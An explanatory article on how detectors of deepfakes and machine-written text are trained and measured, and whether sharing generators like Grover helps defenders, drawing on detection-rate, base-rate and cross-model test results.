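# When defenders and attackers draw from the same generative models

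## Generators, detectors and how detection is measured

Generative models produce new text, images, video, speech or code resembling the examples they were trained on. Criminals use them to impersonate people and write deceptive messages. Security teams use them to generate training material for software that detects those impersonations, and both sides often use the same model. For example, the video model developer LTX offers LTX-2.5 as a download, with free commercial use under a community licence, and according to LTX's documentation it runs on consumer graphics cards. A fraudster trying to get past a bank's video identity check can download the model today, and so can the bank's security team, which raises the question of which side gains more.

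In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup reportedly sent $25 million to thieves after a video meeting with a deepfake (a generated imitation of a real person) of the firm's chief financial officer. Barr (2025), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, describes the case in a speech, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*. A scheme that began in February 2026 took €95 million from the Italian private bank Fideuram with a fake WhatsApp message and a phone call in a lawyer's cloned voice, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Barr grants that the same technology helps banks but thinks fraudsters have the advantage. They can try many victims at little expense and need only a few successes, while a bank must review and test a defence before using it and can lose a lot from one failure. Experiments can answer the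 narrower question of whether a bank that has the fraudster's model catches more of the fraudster's fakes.

### How a detector learns

A detector is a program that scores an item for how likely it is to be generated or malicious. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Features*, set out the usual recipe for images. The developer labels a pile of genuine photographs 0 and a pile of images from one or more generators (the models that make the fakes) 1, then trains a network f to give each image x a score between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of a penalty,

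−[y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))],

where y is the label. A fake that scores 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a fake that scores 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes do most to change the network. Afterwards the security team picks a threshold, and the program raises an alarm for every item above it.

The recipe needs thousands of fakes, and real attacks seldom supply them. Prosecutors told an Amsterdam court that one man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with other people's identity documents and doctored selfies, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). That is extensive fraud and a tiny training set, and all the selfies started from one man's face. A detector trained on them could do well by memorising the face. (The bank caught on because a man's selfie arrived with a woman's identity card.)

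Defenders make synthetic attack samples, which are fake or malicious examples produced with a model to train or test a detector. For *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 2,964 portraits with a speech recording and ran every pair through eight generators that make a still face talk. This produced 23,712 fake clips to compare with 2,964 genuine ones.

More data does not stop detectors from memorising. In Wu and colleagues' ordinary test, the fakes showed different people from the genuine clips, and Xception, a standard image-classification network, separated the two almost perfectly. When the fakes showed the same people as the genuine clips, driven by the same audio, Xception did slightly worse than chance. The researchers suspect that the network had partly learned which people appeared in the fakes and which in the genuine clips.

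### AUROC, false positives and base rates

The most common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random fake above a random genuine item. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three fakes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three genuine items score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the fake scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Xception's AUROC collapsed from 0.9998 to 0.4624.

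Unlike accuracy, AUROC is not affected by the mix of fake and genuine items in the test. Eight of every nine clips in *FairTalking-Bench* are fake, so a program that calls everything fake is right 89% of the time. TALL, a detector trained only on an older collection of face forgeries, reached 88.54% accuracy there, no better than that program, and its AUROC of 0.3575 was below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

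A bank, though, has to choose one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them, including thresholds that no bank would tolerate. The important number in use is the false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags. The team can set this rate without any examples of attacks by scoring many genuine items and placing the threshold so that 1% of them score above it. The detection rate at 1% false positives is then the share of attacks that score above that threshold. In the toy example, the AUROC was 0.78, but a threshold that flags none of the three genuine items catches only one of the three fakes.

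A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still catch few fakes at a low false positive rate. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their own company's detector on deepfake videos that circulated online in 2024. Its AUROC was 0.822, better than the 0.79 of the best commercial rival, but it caught only 24% of fakes at 1% false positives. Even a detector with an AUROC close to 1 can miss most fakes at a strict threshold. FTCN, one of the video detectors that Wu and colleagues trained on their own clips, had an AUROC of 0.9954 and caught 90% of fakes at 1% false positives, but only 37% at 0.1%. The 37% figure is unreliable because the benchmark reserves only about 296 genuine clips for testing, and 0.1% of 296 is less than one clip. Measuring such a low rate properly takes many thousands of genuine items.

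The harm from a given false-positive rate depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among all items received. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 items, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes but also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine items, so more than half of all alarms are wrong. If the bank tightens the threshold to a 0.1% false-positive rate and detection falls to 37%, as FTCN's did, false alarms drop to 990 and nearly four in five alarms are correct, but 6,300 fakes get through.

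The rarer attacks are, the larger the share of alarms that are false, as Stefan Axelsson pointed out for network intrusion in 2000. He gave the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate, where about 99 of every 100 people who test positive are healthy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a filter for malicious computer commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected. They only later worked out that the base rate was the reason, and they advise accepting the extra alarms and having human analysts sift them. This is sensible where analysts are available and missing an attack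 is worse than losing an hour of their time.

### Four degrees of sharing

When two sides "have the same generator", the phrase can cover four quite different situations.

In the closest case, attacker and defender run the same model with similar prompts, the same sampling procedure (the rule by which a model picks among its possible outputs) and the same resolution. A same-generator test evaluates a detector on fakes from the generator that supplied its training fakes. It usually measures this closest case, because researchers tend to make one batch of fakes and split it into training and test sets. Grover is an extreme example, a text generator that its makers also used to detect its own output.

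More often the two sides run the same model in different ways. The fraudster may use different prompts, change the sampling or edit the clip afterwards, and the bank's upload page may compress it again. Miyachi and Uys measured an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of images before further processing, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. Running the images through face-enhancement software instead raised the AUROC to 0.996, so editing can also make fakes easier to detect. Tests that reuse a generator under different conditions also tend to introduce domain shift, a change of topic, source or setting between training and use, which can occur whichever generator made the fakes. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) includes such a test, with two image collections that share many generators but differ in their prompts, genuine photographs and processing.

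An attacker may also use a fine-tuned version of a model the defender has. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some developers encourage it. LTX, for example, publishes a base version of LTX-2.5 for people who want to build specialised models from it. Users can also attach small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that alter style or motion without changing the rest of the model. The modified model may or may not leave the same traces as the original. Zhou and colleagues hold that a detector must be shown to work across even Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two successive versions of one image generator.

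Last, the attacker may use a different model. A cross-generator test measures how well a detector handles this case by using an unseen generator, one that supplied no fakes for training. Here too, the new generator may be more or less similar to the one used in training. In *R²BD* (2026), the detector DIRE, trained on images from StyleGAN2, reached 98.30% accuracy on that generator but 65.68% on other GANs, an older family of models in which two networks improve by competing with each other. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, differ from StyleGAN2 even more than other GANs do. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), each kind of generator leaves its own statistical fingerprint, so a detector that has learned one is not guaranteed to recognize another.

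How close a defender can get to an attacker's generator depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as LTX-2.5, change them, and run the model in private as often as their electricity supply allows.

A paid model stays on the seller's computers. Both sides can buy its output, but the seller sees each request and can refuse it, and nobody outside can inspect or alter the model unless the seller allows it. The price matters more to the side that needs more output. Sand.ai released its video model MAGI-2 on 25 November 2026 at 0.5 yuan per second of high-definition video, about a tenth of the price of the leading paid model, Seedance 2.5, according to a hands-on test by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的MAGI-2* (2026). At those prices, a bank would pay 50,000 yuan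 for 10,000 ten-second training clips from MAGI-2 and about 500,000 yuan for the same number from Seedance, while a fraudster may need only one good clip. Models can also move between categories, and Sand.ai plans to release MAGI-2's weights soon.

Only its owner has access to a private model, so a defender can at best collect its fakes after they appear. Criminals have private models too, since any fraudster who fine-tunes an open model without sharing the result has one. Open release therefore guarantees a bank access to the original model but not to fine-tuned versions of it.

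### Mismatch and overlap

Zhou and colleagues give two reasons why detectors fail on new generators. Different models leave different traces, so the traces a detector learned from one model may be absent from another's output. Also, as models improve, their output becomes more like genuine data and the traces fade. These problems need different remedies, so it helps to name them separately.

Mismatch occurs when a detector fails because the attacks it faces in use differ from those in its training data. Similarly, a cashier who learned to spot one gang's counterfeit notes by their crooked watermark may accept a second gang's notes, which have a straight watermark but the wrong paper, until he studies samples of them. Better training samples reduce mismatch, and Miyachi and Uys provide evidence for this. They trained successive versions of their detector on fresher fakes and tested them on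 media from generators absent from the oldest version's training data. AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. They sell the detector and promote its continual retraining, so they have a commercial interest in the result, but its direction is what one would expect.

Overlap is the failure that occurs when fakes are too similar to genuine items for any detector to separate them. The text message "Running ten minutes late, start without me" is the same string of characters whether a colleague or a language model wrote it, so no number of samples would help a detector tell the two apart from the message alone. Overlap is seldom this complete, and a long video has many more places for a flaw than a short text does, but any overlap sets a mathematical limit on detection that no training can raise.

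A detector may score poorly in a cross-generator test because it was trained on different generators (mismatch) or because the new generator's output is too similar to real data (overlap). To distinguish these causes, researchers can retrain the detector on many samples from the generator it failed on and test it again. If detection recovers, the cause was mismatch. If it stays poor, overlap is more likely, though a detector too weak to find the remaining traces would give the same result.

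### When sharing favours the defence

Sharing a generator favours the defence if, at the same false-positive rate, the detection rate is higher when both sides have the generator than when only the attacker has it. The false-positive rate has to stay fixed because any defender can catch more fakes by lowering the threshold and wrongly flagging more honest customers. DIRE's fall from 98.30% to 65.68% gives some indication of how much a defender might gain from having the attacker's generator. But those figures are accuracies, which combine caught fakes with wrongly flagged genuine images, so they don't show how the detection rate changes at a fixed false-positive rate.

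How valuable sharing appears depends on which generators the defender has in the second case. A bank without the attacker's generator still has others to train its detector on. A detector trained on one old model is a weaker baseline than one trained on hundreds, so comparing against it makes sharing appear more valuable.

The test also assumes that the attacker already has the model. Publishing a model gives it to both sides at once, which may change the number of attacks as well as the share that the bank catches. Suppose a release raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%, which counts as a gain for the defence, but cheap access raises the number of attempts from 1,000 to 3,000. The number of fakes that get through then doubles, from 600 to 1,200.

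## Grover, a text generator used as its own detector

By 2019 language models could write a page of passable news. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a model called Grover to write such articles and looked for the best way to detect them. The best detector they found was Grover itself. They took this as a reason to release strong generators, because defenders would otherwise have little to work with.

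### The adversary and the verifier

The researchers treated fake news as a game between two players, an adversary and a verifier. The adversary generates false stories that must go viral or persuade, and must look genuine to both readers and the verifier. The verifier sorts genuine articles from fakes. It has unlimited genuine news but few fakes from any one adversary. For example, a platform can train on the articles of an account it has blocked, but it has no articles yet from a new account.

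Like other language models, Grover writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability it gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The researchers trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites, with the web domain, date, authors and headline marked off from the body. During training, they split these parts at random and had the model generate some from the others. An adversary can therefore give Grover a headline and a well-known newspaper's domain, get a matching article, and then have Grover invent a byline and improve the headline.

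Grover came in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Training the largest took two weeks and about $25,000 of computing time. Paid raters gave propaganda from known disinformation sites an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover rewrote it.

### Turning the generator into a detector

As Grover reads a text, it computes a list of numbers at each position, called the hidden state, and uses it to predict the next token. To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues put a special marker at the end of each article and fed the hidden state at that point to a small new layer with two outputs, human and machine. They then trained the network on articles labelled as human-written or machine-written, so its output does not indicate whether an article is true.

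The generator was the copy of Grover saved after 800,000 training steps, and the detector started from the copy saved after 700,000. The researchers used different copies to imitate real conditions, in which a verifier would seldom have the exact network that wrote the fakes. This is a weak precaution, because both copies came from the same training run on the same news.

The researchers used news from April 2019, which is later than anything in Grover's training data. Grover generated 10,000 article bodies to match the headlines and other details of real articles, and the researchers added another 10,000 articles written by people for comparison. They trained the detectors on 5,000 of each and kept 8,000 articles for the final test. For every pairing of detector and generator, they tried six settings of the generator's sampling procedure and reported the result for the setting that was hardest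 for the detector.

The researchers compared Grover with other detectors, including GPT-2, OpenAI's general-purpose text generator, and BERT, a Google model that processes text in both directions at once. They first trained BERT further on their news collection. The weakest of the other detectors was FastText, which uses only short runs of words. The table gives the percentage of articles each detector classified correctly, where guessing would score 50.

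| Detector | Parameters | Articles by 1.5B Grover | Articles by 355M Grover | Articles by 124M Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| BERT | 110 million | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |
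| FastText | 11 million | 63.8 | 65.4 | 70.0 |

The paper's abstract reports 92% accuracy for Grover against 73% for the best other detectors, though the best rival in the table reaches only 70.1% on the largest generator. Both comparisons overstate Grover's advantage, because the winning detector had over four times as many parameters as any rival. Grover leads GPT-2 by 9.4 points when both have 355 million parameters and by 3.6 points when both have 124 million, so more than half of the table's 21.5-point gap disappears when the detectors are the same size.

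A detector with 91.6% accuracy is also less useful when fakes are rare. If 1% of articles are fake and the detector errs at the same rate on human and machine articles, about nine in ten of its alarms are false.

The researchers also tested the detector when only a few articles from the adversary's model were available. They trained it on 5,000 generated articles, a small number from the largest Grover and the rest from a smaller version. With 16 to 256 articles from the largest model, accuracy was about 78% when the rest came from the 355-million-parameter version. Without the extra articles, it stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to about 92% as the share from the largest model grew, and reached 98% with more than 5,000 examples.

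### What gives Grover's articles away

Zellers and colleagues blame two flaws, and fixing one causes the other. The first is exposure bias. In training, Grover only continued human text. When it generates an article, it has to continue its own text, including odd choices that no journalist would have made, and each one takes it further from the text it was trained on. The researchers measured this drift with perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Freely sampled articles had higher perplexity than human ones, and the gap grew with length.

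The usual fix is to stop the model from making improbable choices. In nucleus sampling, the generator chooses only from the most probable tokens that together make up a share p of the total probability, say 96%. But human writers sometimes use a word from the excluded 4%. If each human token has a 96% chance of falling inside the limit, a 100-token passage stays inside it with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. For 500 tokens the chance is roughly one in 700 million. A long article with no improbable words is therefore almost certainly machine-written. Detection was hardest with p between 0.94 and 0.98, where neither improbable words nor their absence is most noticeable.

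The missing words are obvious only to a detector that can identify which words the generator would have rated improbable. Another model ranks words differently, so the cutoff is harder for it to detect. The researchers suggest that this is why BERT did badly, and it gives a defender a reason to want the attacker's own generator. Their evidence for this explanation is only indirect. The sampling limit that best fooled BERT was well below the one that best fooled a Grover of similar size.

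They concluded that keeping generators private would leave little recourse against attacks, and they released Grover to researchers.

### Scoring a text by its probability

If the generator's probabilities contain the evidence, a defender can use them directly, without training a detector. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) relies on the observation that a model's own text tends to sit at a small peak of probability, so almost any edit makes it less probable under that model. Human text does not sit at such a peak, so an edit may raise or lower its probability.

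To test a paragraph, DetectGPT first makes about 100 slightly altered copies. It blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone and has a second model, T5, fill the gaps. The suspected generator then scores the original and every copy. The score is the log probability, the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 contribute −0.69 and −2.30, or about −3.0 together. Finally, the program computes

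d = (log probability of the original − average for the copies) ÷ standard deviation of the copies

and calls the paragraph machine-written if d is above a threshold. Suppose the original scores −210 and the copies average −225 with a standard deviation of 5. Then d is 3, and the text looks generated. A human paragraph might score −260 against an average of −261 for its copies, which gives a d of 0.2 for the same spread.

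The method needs no synthetic attack samples. On news written by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, its AUROC was 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. But it is slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewritten copies with a comparison at each position between the token in the text and the tokens the model might have put there. This cut computing time from about 22 hours to four minutes and raised the average AUROC on five open models from 0.955 to 0.989.

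Any such test adds up noisy evidence because generators choose tokens partly at random. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores of the first tokens fluctuate most, which makes short messages harder to check.

### When the scoring model did not write the text

Both tests work best when the defender has the generator that wrote the text and can read its probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues used each of three open models to score text from all three, and detection was best when a model scored its own text. Edits that make a text less probable under the model that wrote it may make it more probable under another.

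Bao and colleagues measured the loss with a single substitute, GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters. Averaged over five generators, DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.874 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.989 to 0.968. These averages include GPT-Neo's own text, on which neither detector's AUROC fell. Over the other four generators, DetectGPT's average fell from 0.949 to 0.847 and Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.987 to 0.960. For both detectors, the share of pairs in which a human text outscores a machine text roughly tripled over those four.

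A cleverer test can make up for much of this. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, pointed out that a detector usually sees a text without the prompt that produced it. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request, the answer looks very improbable, and a simple probability test takes it for human work. Their detector, Binoculars, uses two related models and computes

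B = log perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity.

The top line measures how improbable the text's words are under one model. The bottom line measures how improbable one model's predictions are under the other at the same places, which estimates how improbable any machine's words would be in that context. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. With two small Falcon models as scorers and no training on ChatGPT's output, Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

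Substitutes also did well on commercial models in *kNNProxy* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2026). On text from eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average AUROC was 0.893 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.974 for Binoculars. The researchers then adjusted the Binoculars scorer with samples of machine-written text. Their program stores passages from those samples, each with the token that came next. When it scores a new text, it looks up the most similar passages and blends their next tokens into the substitute's predictions. This raised the AUROC to 0.990 without access to the commercial models' weights.

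The same test includes a rare comparison in which a commercial generator scores its own text. *Glimpse* (2024) describes how to estimate a commercial model's full probabilities from the few that its seller reveals. With GPT-4 scoring GPT-4's text in this way, Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.972, against 0.900 with substitute models. Binoculars reached 0.981 with the two Falcon models, so here a better detection method helped more than scoring with the generator itself. The seller can also withdraw access, and Wong and colleagues note that OpenAI's interface no longer returns the GPT-4 probabilities that this method needs.

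Substitutes did much worse in results from October 2026. In the commercial-model test, the generators continued the first 30 tokens of a human text, but people who misuse language models generally give them instructions. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) gave five recent open models a specific instruction with each text and hid it from the detectors. The average AUROC was 0.588 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.599 for Binoculars, not far above guessing. The detectors' scoring model was small, with 2 billion parameters, which may account for some of the drop. But the same detectors did far better when one of the five generators continued the same human texts without instructions.

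Both detectors rely on the gap between how improbable a text's words are and how improbable a machine's words are expected to be. Wang and colleagues found that instructions lower the expected improbability but leave the actual improbability largely unchanged, which moves machine text towards the human range. Binoculars was built to handle unseen prompts, but it failed on them here. When the researchers gave the detectors access to the generator that wrote the text, two-model tests such as Binoculars again performed best.

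They also found a better signal for defenders who have only a substitute model. A model's uncertainty about the next word rises and falls along a text, and the swings are sharper in machine writing. A score based on the height of the peaks averaged 0.871, but it was only 0.563 on answers to biomedical questions, where human writing is full of technical terms.

On web text, *NormDetect* (2026) reports a 60.3% detection rate for Fast-DetectGPT, which also wrongly flagged 21 of 7,521 human documents. That is about 0.3%, nearly three times the rate its threshold was meant to allow.

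### Does Grover's success justify releasing generators?

The Grover detector had several advantages over its rivals. It shared a training run with the generator, had been trained on a great deal of news, read from left to right as the generator wrote, and in its largest version was bigger than the other models. BERT had some of the news training but read in both directions. GPT-2 read from left to right but had no special training in news. Zellers and colleagues did not test a left-to-right model that someone else had trained on the same news, which would have helped isolate the effect of the shared training run.

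A footnote in the Grover paper suggests that a detector's familiarity with news matters a good deal. A Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles recognised news written by the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, without needing GPT-2 itself. But GPT-2 was worse at writing news than Grover, so its articles were probably easier to detect.

The experiment with smaller models is better evidence that sharing a generator helps the defender, because only the detector's training fakes changed. Accuracy rose from about 78% to 92% as articles from the adversary's own model replaced those from a smaller version, which reduced the mismatch between the fakes the detector trained on and the ones it had to catch. Pretraining the detector on news did not help when it had only a handful of fakes to learn from, but a defender who has the generator can make as many as needed.

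Still, defenders need the generator's output or its probabilities, and a company can provide these without publishing the weights by selling output or scoring texts for others. Bao and colleagues proposed that the sellers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 return a detection score through their own services, which would give defenders the benefit of the generator's probabilities without giving attackers the model. Defenders would then depend on the seller's willingness to keep providing the score, which is a risk because sellers can withdraw access, as OpenAI did with the probabilities.

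Open weights remove that dependence, and the 2026 results make them more valuable than they seemed when substitutes worked well. But the defender still has to know which model to use. If a bank checks each message against 20 candidate generators, each with a 1% false-positive rate, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of genuine messages. Tightening each threshold would lower that figure, but the bank would miss more fakes.

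The case for releasing Grover also depends on the adversary having a strong generator anyway. That was plausible in 2019, since Zellers and colleagues estimated that copying their work would cost about $35,000, including data. But an adversary who trains a separate model is not using Grover, and Zellers and colleagues did not test their detector on a separately trained copy. The 91.6% figure applies to an adversary who downloads Grover, and if errors fall equally on real and fake articles, the detector misses about one fake in twelve.

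## Text detectors facing new language models and new topics

Grover's detector could train on as many articles as it needed from the adversary's own model. A university that checks essays, or a website that screens product reviews, rarely knows which model wrote a suspicious text. It usually relies on a general detector trained on text from several models, which must also handle text from models released later.

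Domain shift, such as a change of topic, can make such a detector fail, though people tend to blame the newest language model. Suppose a detector trained on news articles by GPT-4 does badly on restaurant reviews by Claude. The new model, the new topic, or both could be responsible, and finding out requires a test that changes only one at a time.

### Changing one thing at a time

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, ran such a test. They added a single output layer to RoBERTa, a later version of BERT trained on about ten times as much text, and trained the whole network on FAID, a collection of student theses and paper abstracts. The detector has to classify each text as written by a person, by a model from one of four families (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama), or by a person and a model together.

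FAID has four test sets. Two contain academic text like the training data, and two contain essays from IELTS, an English-language exam. Within each pair, one set uses the four model families seen in training and the other uses Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The table gives the percentage of texts that RoBERTa and two purpose-built detectors classified correctly.

| Test texts | RoBERTa | FAID's own detector | LLM-DetectAIve |
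|---|---|---|---|
| Academic text, familiar models | 93.7 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Academic text, new models | 92.7 | 93.3 | 75.7 |
| Exam essays, familiar models | 72.7 | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| Exam essays, new models | 67.7 | 66.6 | 62.9 |

RoBERTa lost one point on new models when the topic stayed the same, which is within the variation between its training runs. It lost 21 points on the new topic, and another five when the text on that topic also came from new models. The exam essays probably also introduced a new kind of writer, since many IELTS candidates learned English as a second language. The loss on new models is not always small, as LLM-DetectAIve lost almost 19 points on them with the topic unchanged.

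Two other tests by Shen and colleagues support the same conclusion, both at a 1% false-positive rate. A RoBERTa detector trained on peer reviews by three models caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews from five models, two of which were not in the training data. Another, trained on only 500 pairs of a human text and GPT-3.5's polished version of it, caught 78.4% of text from 17 models.

Detectors trained on ChatGPT's answers also worked well on other models. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five detectors on HC3, a collection of questions that both a person and ChatGPT had answered. They first matched the answers by length so that a detector could not learn only that ChatGPT writes more. Then they had five smaller open models answer questions of the same kind. RoBERTa's AUROC was between 0.976 and 0.993 on these models, against 0.9994 on ChatGPT. BERT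 did worse on the smallest Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.917. To catch 95% of that model's answers, it would have to flag a third of the human ones.

The pattern also holds outside English, at least in one test. Kumar, Agrahari and Singh (2026), in *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection*, built detectors on the observation that machine-written text changes less than human text when a language model rewrites it. Their detector M-TRUST has a model rewrite each text in five ways, for example by translating it into English and back or by making it more formal. A trained network then reads the original and the five rewrites together. So two models can be new here, the one that wrote the text and the one that rewrites it for the detector. Kumar and colleagues tried all four combinations on Hindi text, with these accuracies for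 M-TRUST:

| Author of the machine text | Same rewriting model as in training | New rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, as in training | 98.4% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4, Bard or Gemma-7B | 98.2% | 86.2% |

Detection scores barely changed when the text came from new language models, but switching to a new rewriting model lowered them by nine points or more. The defender can avoid that drop because they choose the rewriting model and can keep it for as long as it stays available. The models that wrote the test text are old by now, though, so a result on GPT-4 is weak evidence about text from late 2026.

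### When a new model does matter

Detectors do worse with a new model when they have less text to judge. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) worked with single sentences from scientific abstracts, training a small detector on one language model's sentences and testing it on another's. Detectors almost always caught more than 89% of sentences from the model they had trained on. But one trained on Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Length probably accounts for much of the contrast with HC3, where the detectors had whole answers to judge.

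Pangram, a commercial detector, had been nearly perfect on older models, but it did much worse on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released on 5 March 2026. When Ren and colleagues gave it whole abstracts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten, it marked only 34% of them as written or assisted by AI. Differences in topic between its human and AI training texts can't account for this drop. Pangram's developers collect human texts from dozens of domains and have language models write a "mirror" of each one, with the same content in different words, so these synthetic attack samples match the genuine texts exactly in topic.

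The company's own test found that Pangram caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues could not explain the difference, but suggest that their texts may have been too short or too far from Pangram's training data. Neither the new model nor the unusual data seems to have been enough to cause the failure alone, because Pangram did well on older models' versions of the same kind of abstract and, by its maker's account, on other text from GPT-5.4. The combination lowered its performance, much as new models lowered RoBERTa's performance more on exam essays than on academic text.

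A new version of Pangram in May 2026 detected GPT-5.4's abstracts much better, which points to mismatch. The abstracts contained enough evidence for detection, but the older version had not learned to use it. For about two months, anyone who passed off GPT-5.4's abstracts as their own had a good chance of going unnoticed.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

In practice, topic and model usually change together. Shen and colleagues imitated this by training a RoBERTa detector on each of four collections and testing every detector on all four. The collections were FAID, IntelLabs (peer reviews by five models), MAGE (ten topics and 27 models) and MIRAGE (five topics and 17 models). For comparison, they added the detector that OpenAI released in 2019 for GPT-2 text. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate.

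| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-2 text (OpenAI, 2019) | 11.3 | 19.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The four RoBERTa detectors caught 88% of machine-written text on average when tested on their own collection and 31% when tested on another. Detectors trained on other collections did best on peer reviews, though the one trained on MAGE still missed nearly half of the machine-written reviews. On MAGE, the three newer detectors trained on other collections did worse than OpenAI's seven-year-old detector, probably because MAGE includes text by models from the GPT-2 era.

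AUROC would have hidden some of these failures. On FAID, for example, the detector trained on MIRAGE had an AUROC of 0.920.

Training a detector on several collections of text doesn't reliably make up for having no training text from the collection it is tested on. Shen and colleagues merged three collections and tested on the fourth. When they left out MAGE, the best merged detector reached an AUROC of only 0.610. When they left out FAID, it reached 0.828, below the 0.920 of the detector trained on MIRAGE alone.

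### Human writers taken for machines

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of a new topic alone by training RoBERTa on nine of MAGE's ten topics and testing it on the tenth, repeating this for each topic. The same 27 models wrote the machine text throughout. RoBERTa detected an average of 58.8% of machine text at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 80.1% when it was trained on every topic. Detection ranged from 27.4% on XSum, a collection of news articles, to 86.6% on arguments from an online debating forum.

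On an unfamiliar topic, the detector scored 99.4% of 10,000 test texts below 0.05 or above 0.95, and 31% of these confident verdicts were wrong. It seldom missed machine-written texts, but it gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human-written texts (60.4%) a score of at least 0.95, marking them as almost certainly machine-written. These account for nearly all of the confident mistakes.

The same detector can catch 58.8% of fakes at 1% false positives because Shen and colleagues reset the threshold using human texts from the new topic. Many machine texts scored even closer to 1 than the human texts did, so a threshold close enough to 1 still separated some of them. A team that kept an ordinary threshold of 0.95 would have wrongly accused three in five human writers. It could discover the problem before accusing anyone, without needing any fakes, by scoring a few hundred texts from the new topic that people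 certainly wrote.

Baidya and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their ChatGPT-trained detectors on ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple language. Against the five open models, the AUROC of DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, fell to between 0.499 and 0.607, which is close to guessing. It gave human answers an average score of 0.85, on a scale where 1 means machine-written. RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.974 on answers by the model Mistral-7B, but its accuracy there was only 79.7%. It scored almost every machine answer close to 1, so nearly all its errors were on human answers, and it must have flagged about two in five of those.

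The change of topic in that test was small, because HC3 draws 69% of its questions from the same Reddit forum. The detectors may have learned quirks of how researchers assembled each collection, as well as how people and machines write. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found signs of this in simpler detectors that use measured features of the writing. Tree-based classifiers, which can fit complicated rules, did best on the collection they had trained on but picked up patterns peculiar to it. Simpler linear classifiers transferred more consistently.

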